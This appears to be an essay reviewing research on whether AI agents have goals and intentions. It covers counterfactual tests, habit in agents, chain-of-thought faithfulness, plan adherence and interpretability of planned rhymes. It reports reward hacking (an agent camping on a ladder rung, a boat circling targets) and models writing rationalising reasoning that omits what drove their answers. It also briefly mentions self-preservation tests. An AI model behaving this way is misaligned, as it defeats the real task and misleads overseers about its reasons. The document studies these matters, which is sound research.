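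Longer training can change the result. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* reports that moderately trained rats adapt when the reward loses its value, while overtrained rats keep following the same path. The same pattern appears when the reward stays the same but the sequence of events leading to it changes. The effect of training is harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments that failed to create habits in healthy volunteers through repetition.

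The test can also make goal-directed actions look like habits if the experimenters don't reduce the outcome's value enough, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Telling the booking agent that the meeting *might* move online would have this flaw, since buying a ticket would still be sensible. Experimenters also withhold feedback during the test so that the subject can't learn from it. For an agent, this means looking at its first action after it receives the news, before the booking site can reject the payment.

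An animal may press a lever out of habit, without wanting to press it for its own sake. So if an agent still takes a step after the other goal is removed, one can test for habit by putting an obstacle in the way. A habit should fail or stall when the usual response is blocked, whereas an agent that wanted the ticket for its own sake would try another website.

### A formal definition of intended outcomes

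*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the counterfactual test into a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intended its action to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, provided it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

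The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It contains a decision, variables describing the world, and the agent's utilities. Each variable other than the decision is a function of its causes. Background circumstances, such as whether the trains are running, have probabilities, and a complete specification of these circumstances is called a setting. Given a setting, the agent's policy, π, determines everything else.

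Under this definition, an agent following π intentionally causes certain outcomes if they belong to a set *Y* for which some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

E<sub>π</sub>[Σ*U*] ≤ E<sub>π̂</sub>[Σ*U*, with *Y* fixed as under π]

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it actually does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in *Y* happened anyway. *Y* must be minimal, so that no smaller set satisfies the inequality. Strictly, *Y* is fixed only in certain settings, and the set of those settings must also be minimal, so that outcomes that would have happened by luck don't count as intended.

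Suppose Maya's attendance is worth 10 to the booking agent and the effort of buying a ticket is worth −2. Buying the ticket then gives a total of 8, and doing nothing gives 0.

| Outcome that comes about regardless | Value of doing nothing | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Maya has a ticket | 10 | Yes, since 10 ≥ 8 |
| Maya is at the meeting | 10 | Yes, since 10 ≥ 8 |
| Maya has a confirmation email | 0 | No, since 0 < 8 |

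Guaranteeing both the ticket and the email would also give 10, but the ticket is enough by itself, so minimality excludes the email. The set needs several members when no single reason is sufficient. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, but who would not give for any one of these reasons alone.

The definition counts both the ticket and the meeting as intended. Ward and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they want anyone who intends an end to count as intending the necessary means. The definition separates means from side effects, but to tell means from ends, one must also guarantee the meeting and check whether the agent still gets the ticket.

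An observer usually doesn't know an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. If the observer fixes an outcome in the real environment and the agent changes its policy in response, the agent intended that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always chooses the best policy, whatever the observer fixes, and that departs from the alternative only when it gains by it. Without the second condition, an agent might keep taking a pointless step because the step didn't lower its utility.

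Researchers have applied the behavioural definition to an agent that another team had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When that team put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course.

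### Bananas, monkeys and an ambulance

Ward and colleagues then tried the definition on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him medical help.

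In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user mentioned a banana in the question, it agreed that this was a good choice and didn't hint. If the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. The apple question serves the same purpose as the lunch-menu message, because it shows that GPT-4 didn't stop hinting in the banana case merely because the user had named a fruit.

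The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed the user to say "monkey" first, hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". Ward and colleagues take this as evidence of an instrumental goal. The behaviour shows that GPT-4 was trying to get the user to say "monkey", but a model that wanted this for its own sake would also have stopped asking once the user had said it. A better test would have the user say "banana" straight away and see whether GPT-4 still tried for "monkey".

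The method went wrong in one case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or the word may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. On both readings, the added sentence changed more than what the user already knew. This problem is hard to avoid with language models, because the experimenter usually fixes an outcome by adding words to the prompt, and those words may have other effects. These are also single conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way.

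### A key without a door

Arghal and colleagues report data from more trials in their grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B. They used a search algorithm to find the shortest routes and counted a move as correct if it lay on one of them. In the basic task, they generated ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each grid. Averaged over grid sizes, the model's accuracy fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes where every route was a corridor.

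To study instrumental goals, they added a key and a locked door. The prompt told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and explained that it had to pick up the key before it could open a door. They ran two versions 100 times each:

| | Locked door in the way | Key but no door |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% |

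Removing the door is a counterfactual test of whether the model takes the key in order to get through the door. The model always fetched the key when it needed to, and left it alone in 83% of runs when it didn't. So it usually took the key to get through the door, but the task doesn't explain why it sometimes took the key when it didn't need it.

Arghal and colleagues also found that 75% of the model's non-optimal moves in the grids without a door went towards the key. There were few such moves, however, and a random mistake would head towards the key about half the time, because on an open grid two of the four directions usually bring an agent closer to any given square. Comparing the figure with one for the same grids with the key removed would give a better idea of whether the key attracted the model.

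A third version had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key, although its individual moves were slightly more accurate with the key (76.0% against 74.3%). With about a hundred pairs of runs, the four-point gap in success could easily be due to chance. The preference for the key's route is clearer, but it doesn't fail the counterfactual test as the detours do, because an agent pursuing only the goal could take either route, and the key may merely have broken the tie.

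### What the probes could read

The probes that reconstructed a map from the model's internal activity identified about 70% of squares correctly. They located the agent and the goal well, on average within two squares of their true positions even on the largest grids, but were poor at finding walls. On eleven-by-eleven grids, a simple linear probe reached only 39.1% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for the more flexible one, so the network doesn't seem to store the map in a form that is easy to read off.

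Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from a single snapshot of its activity. The best version predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had written any reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of decoding the map fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the network from representing the surroundings towards choosing the next move.

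Altering a single layer did not change the model's moves. The researchers could change them by copying activity into all layers at once from a run in which the goal or the agent stood somewhere else, but only when they copied it in the description of the grid or just before the answer. The information that controls the choice therefore seems to be spread over many layers. These results do not show whether the network represents the key as a means to the goal, because the researchers ran the probes only on grids without keys, and the probes had no category for a key or a door.

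### Habit, association or misreading?

Picking up the useless key resembles a rat's continuing to press a lever, but habit in the psychologists' sense is a doubtful explanation. Arghal and colleagues didn't train the model on these grids, and the prompt showed it only the current map and whether it was carrying the key. The model therefore couldn't have formed a habit during the experiment, though it could have acquired one in its original training.

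Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrides the goal in the prompt. This would also explain the preference for the route with the key. One could test the conjecture by replacing the key with a "pebble" that opens doors under the same rules. If the association is the cause, the agent should pick up fewer useless pebbles than useless keys.

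Misreading is at least as plausible an explanation for some of the detours. Even when the grid had no door, the prompt stated in bold type that the model must get the key before opening a door. The researchers had also set the model's reasoning level to low, because otherwise it didn't finish the hardest grids. The model could have skimmed the map and assumed there was a door, which would make its detour a sensible step in a mistaken plan. Stating in the prompt that the grid has no door would test this, as would training a probe to detect whether the model represents one. The published results don't show whether association or misreading caused the detours, and both could have contributed.

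*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agents sometimes act out of habit. The researchers interrupted agents partway through tasks, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and explicitly allowed them to ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in a game of household chores, 36.7% in a game of school science, and 94.6% in a simulated online shop. In the household game, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next move, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, but only 28.9% of the time when a choice remained open.

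Blanking out the task is a weak form of devaluation. An agent holding a book beside a shelf can still reasonably guess that someone wanted the book on the shelf. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave agents a complete new task for which the old next step was wrong. For example, if the page offers blue and red and the customer now wants red, an agent that still selects blue is no longer doing so to meet the customer's request. They tested models at several points while fine-tuning them on recordings of successful runs. In most settings, the models repeated the unsuitable step more often as training went on, much as overtrained rats do. The models also paid less attention to the words of the task and more to the current situation.

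In one case, a model was given a new task, to put two mobile phones in a safe. It restated the task correctly but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, which a misread instruction can't easily explain. Liu and colleagues think that in ordinary training a model can predict the recorded action either by checking the task or by continuing a familiar sequence, and that the training doesn't require it to check. When they added a penalty for becoming less sensitive to a change of task, a model with eight billion parameters repeated fewer unsuitable steps, and its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

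### Do instrumental goals come with limits?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that a means differs from an end in more than its place in the plan. They imagine someone whose only aim is to bake a chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, the baker doesn't mind. But if the baker has run out of cocoa powder and goes out to buy some, a melted oven or broken eggs would be a problem, because the cake still needs an oven and eggs. The goal of getting cocoa therefore includes an implicit condition that doing so mustn't spoil the rest of the plan.

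A chef who bakes the cake for the sake of a restaurant's business has more conditions to meet. She doesn't know what the next customers will order, so she avoids wasting ingredients that might be useful later. She also puts the eggs back where the other chefs expect to find them. Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. They suggest building a system with only instrumental goals and no final ones, which would avoid interfering with whatever plans others might have.

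This gives the observer another sign to look for. If the booking agent spends the whole travel budget on a first-class ticket and leaves Maya with no way home, it isn't treating the ticket as one part of her trip. But subgoals don't automatically come with such limits. In Spector's stack procedure, the program removes a goal once it holds, and nothing prevents a later step from undoing it. A planner avoids undoing other parts of the plan only if something makes it check for conflicts. Final goals can also limit each other. A baker with two final goals, the cake and a clean kitchen, would also be careful with the eggs.

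Commenters on Wentworth and Lorell's post made the more practical objection that the other chefs want the same thing as the first one. A chef devoted to the restaurant has no reason to spare a taxi driver in another city, and the kitchen's rules do little to protect the cockroaches in it. Wentworth and Lorell answer that many different final goals may impose roughly the same limits, so an agent that respected those limits would leave room for most people's plans. Another commenter pointed out that closing a restaurant for renovation can serve its long-term success while making every chef's present job impossible. In a war, one side's plan may consist largely of wrecking the other's. The proposal therefore depends on how similar the limits are across different goals, which Wentworth and Lorell leave to future research.

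### Stuck at the top of the ladder

Another difficulty is that a system may keep pursuing a step after it stops being useful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player crosses a ladder to fetch a key. The agent's reward model, trained on human judgements, also rewarded positions from which success was likely. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In a similar case, developers rewarded an agent in a boat race for hitting targets along the course, and it drove in circles hitting the same targets without finishing a lap.

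Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. Their example has three states. In the first, the agent waits and earns nothing. From there it can reach a second, which costs 1 for each step it spends there, and from the second it can go on to the goal, which pays a large reward and returns it to waiting. Suppose that the goal pays 100 and that the agent leaves the waiting state with a probability of 1 in 100 at each step. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average:

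| Policy | True reward per step | Reward per step if training credits the second state with 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Go on to the goal each time | (−1 + 100)/102 = 0.97 | (5 + 100)/102 = 1.03 |
| Stay in the second state | −1 | 5 |

An agent trained on the mistaken rewards will stay in the second state forever, which is the worst it could do under the true rewards. The danger is greatest when the goal is hard to revisit and the step towards it is easy to repeat.

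Wentworth and Lorell could reply that the top rung was a means only for the task's designers. For the agent it had become an end, and it lacked the limits that Wentworth and Lorell say only means have, so the case fits their distinction. That seems right, but it also shows that a trained system may not treat a step as a means just because its designers intended it as one. The mistake can be avoided, though. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method for rewarding progress towards a goal without changing which policies are best.

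## Does the written plan determine what the system does?

If the agent's written plan reliably controlled its actions, readers could learn the purpose of each step from the plan. In the plan, Maya needs the ticket for the train and the train for the meeting, so nobody would have to cancel the meeting to find out what the ticket was for. Whether readers can rely on the plan in this way depends on what a plan has to do for an agent and whether words in a model's context can do it.

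### What plans do for people

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed an influential account of what plans do for human agents, in which intentions are elements of partial plans (Bratman 1987). *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988) turned this account into a design for artificial agents. The design starts from the fact that deliberation takes time and the world can change while an agent deliberates. Plans help by limiting how much thinking is left to do.

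Suppose someone decides to read a certain book today. She must then decide whether to borrow it or buy it. Her plans also rule out some options. If she plans to pay for the book in cash, she can't also plan to spend all her cash at lunch. She could if she had decided to buy the book but not how to pay, since she might use a credit card. She also doesn't keep asking herself whether to read the book, a feature that Bratman and his co-authors call stability.

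An agent must sometimes reconsider even a stable plan. In one design, a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, while an override mechanism picks out problems and opportunities that justify thinking again. The plan saves no deliberation if the override reacts to every surprise, but an override that reacts to too few lets the agent carry on after its expectations have clearly failed.

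They also distinguish the plans an agent has adopted from "plans-as-recipes", which the agent merely knows about. A person can know three ways of getting to Leeds and intend to use none of them. A generated plan could be either kind, so we have to ask whether it functions as an adopted plan.

Text in a model's context can easily prompt the model to consider how to reach a goal. Once the agent has written that Maya needs a ticket, it is more likely to write next about how to get one. It is harder for the text to rule out options, because an ordinary scaffold has no component that checks each proposed action against the plan. If the plan is to take the 7.40, the model can still book a later train. The plan can only make that less likely, and experiments are needed to measure by how much.

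It is even harder to establish that the plan is stable. Its words stay in the context until the software shortens the history, but their presence doesn't commit the system to following them. The model works out each step from the whole history, so it could drop the plan without deciding to, or keep following it after the manager's news has made it pointless.

A written plan guides an agent's action if changing the plan would have changed the action to match. If the agent would have done the same thing whatever it had written, the plan only accompanies the action.

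### Changing the reasoning to see whether the action changes

Researchers test a model's chain of thought in the same way, and ask how faithful it is, meaning how far it reflects what produced the answer. They have several methods:

- Cut the reasoning off partway and make the model answer at once. If the answer is the same, the missing part made no difference to it.
- Insert a mistake and let the model continue from there.
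- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler, to see whether its content matters or only its length.
- Plant a hint in the prompt that favours one answer. Then check whether the answer moves towards the hint and whether the reasoning mentions it.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations that rationalised those answers. Chen and colleagues reported the same of newer reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that rationalises a suggested answer must have been moving towards that answer before it wrote the reasons. Suppose the office manager mentions that the director owns shares in one railway company, and the agent then books that company "because it is punctual". This explanation might be true of the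 company and still leave out the reason the agent chose it.

Written reasoning that omits a hint the model used is incomplete, but it may still have influenced the answer. Researchers can test for that influence by cutting or corrupting the text and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did both in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They found that the amount of after-the-fact reasoning varied considerably between tasks and was not strongly related to how much the reasoning improved the model's accuracy. Even for one model, therefore, no single rate of faithfulness applies to all tasks.

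Researchers have since made the tests stricter. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it meets two conditions. First, the text must support the same position throughout, which rules out cases where a model reasons towards one answer and gives another, even if the answer it gives is right. Second, inserting contrary reasoning must change the model's position, either in its later reasoning or in its answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies a similar test to agents by replacing one step with a contradictory one and having the agent redo every later step.

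An edit can also change an answer by confusing the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses interventions that each target a known answer, and counts them as successful only if the model switches to that answer. For the booking agent, one could change "the 7.40 arrives at 9.35" to "the 7.40 arrives at 10.35". If the agent then looks for an earlier train, its choice depended on the arrival time it had written down. If it buys the same ticket, the choice depended on something else. If its output stops making sense, we learn only that the edit disrupted it.

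### When does the model make up its mind?

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how decisions formed in GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the earlier key-and-door experiments, as it moved through a similar grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions, forced it to choose one of the four directions immediately, and recorded the probability of each direction.

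In the first tenth of the reasoning, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected if it had no preference. By the last quarter, the probability had risen to 0.92. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. So it usually wasn't just writing a justification for a move it had chosen at the outset.

But in the median decision, the model's preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the text also stated a choice, and the forced answers had almost always settled before that point, typically 523 tokens earlier. The second half of the reasoning may therefore compare two directions when the outcome is already fairly certain.

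The researchers also took the prompt for one decision and attached part of the reasoning from another decision, which had ended in a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that prompt. It mostly followed the borrowed reasoning, even though that reasoning was about a different situation.

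Even a single sentence could redirect it. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model and added a statement that its second choice was the correct move. How often this worked depended on how strongly the model already favoured the move it would eventually make:

| Probability of the eventual move before the added sentence | Cases in which the model switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
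| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so interruption alone doesn't explain the switches.

These strong effects show that text in the context can guide action, but they are weaker evidence that the model's own reasons guided it when nobody interfered. A sentence declaring one move correct works partly like an instruction, and a model may obey it without having relied on its earlier reasoning. The ease of switching also counts against treating the choice as a plan in Bratman's sense, since a person who changed course whenever someone said another course was right would have very unstable plans.

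A model may write something true and still not use it. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly answered a separate question about whether a wall blocked its way, but chose to move straight into the wall.

### Reasoning that the task can't do without

Suppose the agent has to plan a journey on several trains, comparing fares and allowing time for connections, and always gets this wrong when it must answer at once. If it succeeds after writing out the times and prices, the answer probably depends on what it wrote. But if it only has to choose between two direct trains, it may be able to do that without writing anything, and then add a reason that fits. The explanation could read equally well in both cases, so we have to test whether the agent can do the task without writing anything first.

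Lanham and colleagues found some support for this argument. Of their question sets, AQuA and LogiQA produced the most faithful reasoning by some margin. They suggested that the models relied more on reasoning for these questions because they had a limited ability to answer them without it. Both sets also involve logical reasoning, which might make it clearer that the answer should follow from the steps. But faithfulness on a given task varied with the model's capabilities, which fits the first explanation better because the questions had not changed.

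As models improve, they can do more without writing anything down, so their explanations of a given task may become worse evidence of how they did it, even as their answers get better. Harder tasks may make written reasoning necessary again. When researchers quote a model's reasoning from a test of self-preservation, it helps to know whether the model could have acted the same way without writing it.

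Written reasoning can be necessary for an agent's choice and still omit something that influenced it. The agent might be unable to compare fares without writing them down, but consider only one company's fares because of the remark about the director's shares. The written sums would then determine which ticket it bought from that company, but the text would not show why it had ignored the others.

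### Do agents carry out the plans they announce?

An agent may have to take dozens of actions under one plan, getting a new result from the environment after each. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared plans with actions over whole tasks. Three models each chose a type of plan, wrote one, and then worked through the task in an ordinary loop with the plan in their context. A program matched the declared steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as preserved if every step it could score occurred in the declared order, regardless of how many extra actions the agent took in between.

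| Tasks | Runs that preserved the plan, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld) | 21.5–27.4% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28.2–44.6% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 12.1–25.4% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 42.2–67.9% |

On household chores, Google's Gemma-4-26B preserved longer plans less often: 49.6% of those with four or five steps, 4.8% of those with six or seven, and none of those with more. Some decline is inevitable because a longer plan offers more chances to depart from it, but if the risk at each step had stayed the same, the model would have preserved roughly 36% of its six- and seven-step plans. The additional decline may have occurred because longer plans went with harder tasks, or because the plan lost influence as the history grew.

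A low score doesn't always mean that the plan failed to guide the agent. If the plan is to search two cupboards for a mug and the mug is in the first, a sensible agent skips the second, as Bratman's agents would, but the program would probably count the plan as broken. The percentages are also rough. Two human judges who assessed 100 runs agreed only modestly (0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

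DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 48% of household chores with a plan in its context and 44% without one. On software repair, it did slightly worse with a plan, at 36% against 38.4%. When Oota and colleagues replaced the ordinary loop with software that split the plan into subgoals and gave each one to a separate worker, success rose to 84% on the chores and 44.2% on the repairs. That software also changes how the agent divides its work, so following the plan may not account for all of the gain. But it provides something like the machinery that Bratman and colleagues thought an agent needed, and it makes the plan's structure control what happens next. Whether a written plan determines behaviour can therefore depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself.

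In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) varied the plans that people had written for SWE-agent, a programming agent, to see what the agent did. They examined 21,120 runs with four different models. The standard plan for fixing a bug has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and check that the edit works. In other runs, they left out a phase, added one, changed the order, repeated the plan every five steps or removed it.

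The researchers scored each run on whether it covered the phases, kept them in order and avoided extra ones. An agent that tried to reproduce a bug before looking through the code scored three quarters for order, because three of the four phases were still in the right sequence. Devstral-small, a coding model, consistently followed the phases in order but added others, while OpenAI's GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test.

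Without any plan, the agents fell back on workflows they had learned in training, which partly overlapped with the standard plan. So an agent that appears to follow its plan may partly be doing what it would have done anyway. Comparisons between versions of the plan are better evidence that it had an effect. Agents fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, and a poor plan hurt their performance more than having no plan. Leaving out a phase reduced success even when the agent had usually ignored that phase, so a plan can affect an agent's work without the agent following it.

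Periodic reminders reduced departures from the plan and improved success. The plan was already in the context, so the reminders added no new information. They probably helped because the original words had lost some of their influence as the agent accumulated files and error messages. This is another way a plan in the context falls short of a stable commitment.

### Plans that nobody writes down

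A model can also plan without writing the plan down. Maar and colleagues call planning implicit when the model's internal activity represents a word the model will produce later, and that representation affects the words it produces before then.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They looked at the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for particular concepts. Before the model had written any of the second line, they found features that represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the end so that the new word made sense. When they added a feature for "green", the model ended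 the line with "green", although it didn't rhyme.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended with "jaguar". Together, these results resemble a counterfactual test carried out inside the model. The model found another rhyme when "rabbit" was unavailable, much as the booking agent might try a second website. It also stopped ending the line with "rabbit" when the rhyme feature was suppressed, which suggests that it had chosen the word partly because it rhymed.

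Maar and colleagues note that this evidence consists of a small number of persuasive examples from a single model that outsiders can't inspect. They therefore tested 23 openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method:

1. Record the model's average internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick", and at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain".
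2. Subtract the first average from the second and multiply the difference by 1.5.
3. Give the model a new line that rhymes with "sick", add the result to its activity at one position near the end of that line, and let it write the next line.

Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. To check that the change affected more than the last word, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply an ending. It tended to choose the rhyme they had steered it towards, so the earlier words in the second line were already leading to that rhyme. In one case, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

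The effect also appeared outside poetry. When researchers steered a model from answering "eye" to answering "heart", it used "an" less often and "a" more often, even though the article comes before the noun.

A planned rhyme meets some of the requirements for wanting in the functional sense. A state forms before the rhyme is written and helps select words that lead to it. But the plan covers a single line of text, and these experiments don't show that a model holds a goal in this form through a long task.

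Similar edits failed in the grid, which is a reason for caution. Okcu and colleagues altered the model's internal activity over the last twelve tokens of its reasoning, from which they could predict how decided it was. Pushing the activity towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Replacing all the activity there with activity from another decision redirected at most 20.8% of choices. A plausible explanation is that the model could still recover its choice from the rest of the reasoning, which remained in the context, whereas the poem contained no written record of the planned rhyme. Okcu and colleagues claim only that these particular edits failed to control the move, so the model may still have used the information.

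### Can one read a goal from the inside?

Chalmers's propositional interpretability programme aims to describe a system's internal states as attitudes towards propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting to win. As The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* explains, he proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's relevant attitudes. For the booking agent, a log might include the goal of getting Maya to the meeting, the judgement, with probability 0.9, that the 7.40 arrives in time, and the goal of getting a ticket for the 7.40. Chalmers also suggests recording the reasons for each attitude, which would show whether the agent wanted the ticket in order to get Maya to the meeting. He uses "attitude" in a broad sense that doesn't require consciousness, and he accepts that any real log would be partial.

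No existing method can produce such a log. Researchers can find a feature that stands for a concept, such as "rabbit", but they can't tell from the concept alone whether the model expects a rabbit, is describing one or is working towards the word. Chalmers draws on two principles to connect internal states with what they represent, one based on what a state reliably correlates with and the other on how the system uses it. The rhyme experiments provide evidence of use, because changing the feature changed the line.

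Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that researchers can't settle what to call an internal state by examining it in isolation. For example, someone can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. Belief and acceptance can both guide action and occur across many topics, so a probe that detects what a model treats as true may not distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and see what the system does. Friedman and Duede think the same holds for desire, which on one account they discuss involves dispositions to act, to attend to relevant information and to take pleasure in the outcome. Goldstein and Levinstein put considerable weight on our complete access to a model's internals, but Friedman and Duede argue that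 such access may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

The philosopher Iwan Williams, a guest on AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, has asked whether the features a language model uses to plan rhymes meet Bratman's conditions for intentions. Williams concludes that they can direct what the model writes and represent outcomes that are some way off. Whether they involve commitment is more doubtful, because a rhyme the model doesn't use can still influence how it writes the line, as though the choice were still open. Friedman and Duede reply that people also shape their plans to keep a good alternative available. For example, someone might choose a slightly slower train because a later one also reaches Leeds in time. The record of the model's internal activity fits both readings. One test would be to block the first rhyme halfway through the line and see whether the model moves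 smoothly to the second.

Friedman and Duede are right that calling a state a desire requires evidence of what it does in varied circumstances. They mainly oppose relying on internal methods alone, and want to combine them with behavioural tests. The rhyme experiments already combine the two kinds of evidence, since the researchers altered an internal state and then observed what the model wrote.

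Internal evidence helps most with a claim about behaviour when observation leaves several explanations open, as with the agent that picked up useless keys. The timing of a decision can show that a reason came too late to have produced it. Internal evidence might also help with the problem Bellot and colleagues identified, that even unlimited observation of an agent in old situations may not show what it will choose in a new one. If researchers found a state that steered the agent's choices, they could examine it before the new situation arose. They would still have to test whether the state worked the same way in other circumstances, and the grid and rhyme experiments each cover only a narrow range of them.

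## Does the goal belong to the prompt, the character, the model or the whole agent?

On Monday the office manager tells the agent to buy Maya a ticket for the 7.40. The website rejects the card and then crashes, but the agent gets the ticket. On Tuesday the client postpones the meeting, so the manager opens a new session with the same model and scaffold and tells it to cancel the ticket. The agent works just as hard at that. What it wants depends on whether "it" means a single session or the model. Monday's session wanted Maya to have a ticket, and Tuesday's wanted her not to have one. The same model wrote the text in both sessions, so if the model wants anything, it has to be something compatible with both errands, such as doing what the manager asks.

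The goal might belong to the prompt, the model, the whole agent or the persona. A persona is the character that a model's text presents, in this case a conscientious booking assistant. To tell these apart, one can change one part of the system at a time and see whether it still pursues the same outcome:

| If the goal belongs to | New prompt | New persona | New scaffold | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
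| The prompt | Goal changes with the text | Same goal | Same goal | Same goal, if the new model is capable enough |
| The persona | Same goal, unless the prompt changes the character | Goal changes | Same goal | Same goal, if the new model plays the same character |
| The model | Same underlying goal, different errand | Same goal | Same goal | Goal may change |
| The whole agent | Goal may change | Goal may change | Goal may change | Goal may change |

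The booking agent doesn't fit any single row. Whether it buys or cancels depends on the prompt, but if on both days it refuses to use a stolen card, the refusal more likely comes from its persona or its weights. The last row is compatible with any result, so it is informative only if we can say which parts of the agent matter.

### Characters and the model that writes them

Perhaps the model wanted nothing on either day, and only wrote the part of a booking agent that wanted something. The writer janus set out this idea in "Simulators", a 2022 LessWrong post, and *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed it into an account of chatbots. A developer's prompt describes a character and often gives sample dialogue, and the model continues this text with the sort of thing such a character would say. On this account, the goals belong to the character.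 Shanahan et al. call the model, together with the software that samples text from it, a simulator, and say that it has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions".

"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improvising performer rather than an actor with a script, because it doesn't choose a definite character in advance. Suppose someone plays twenty questions with a chatbot and asks it to think of an object. At the end, it names one that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have settled on one at the start. The same applies to characters. The instruction to get Maya to Leeds fits both an agent that would stay within the travel budget and one that would overspend to get her there, and perhaps the model doesn't settle on either until the cheap tickets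 run out. But we shouldn't assume that a model never commits early, since in the rhyme experiments Claude 3.5 Haiku was planning towards a particular word before it wrote the line.

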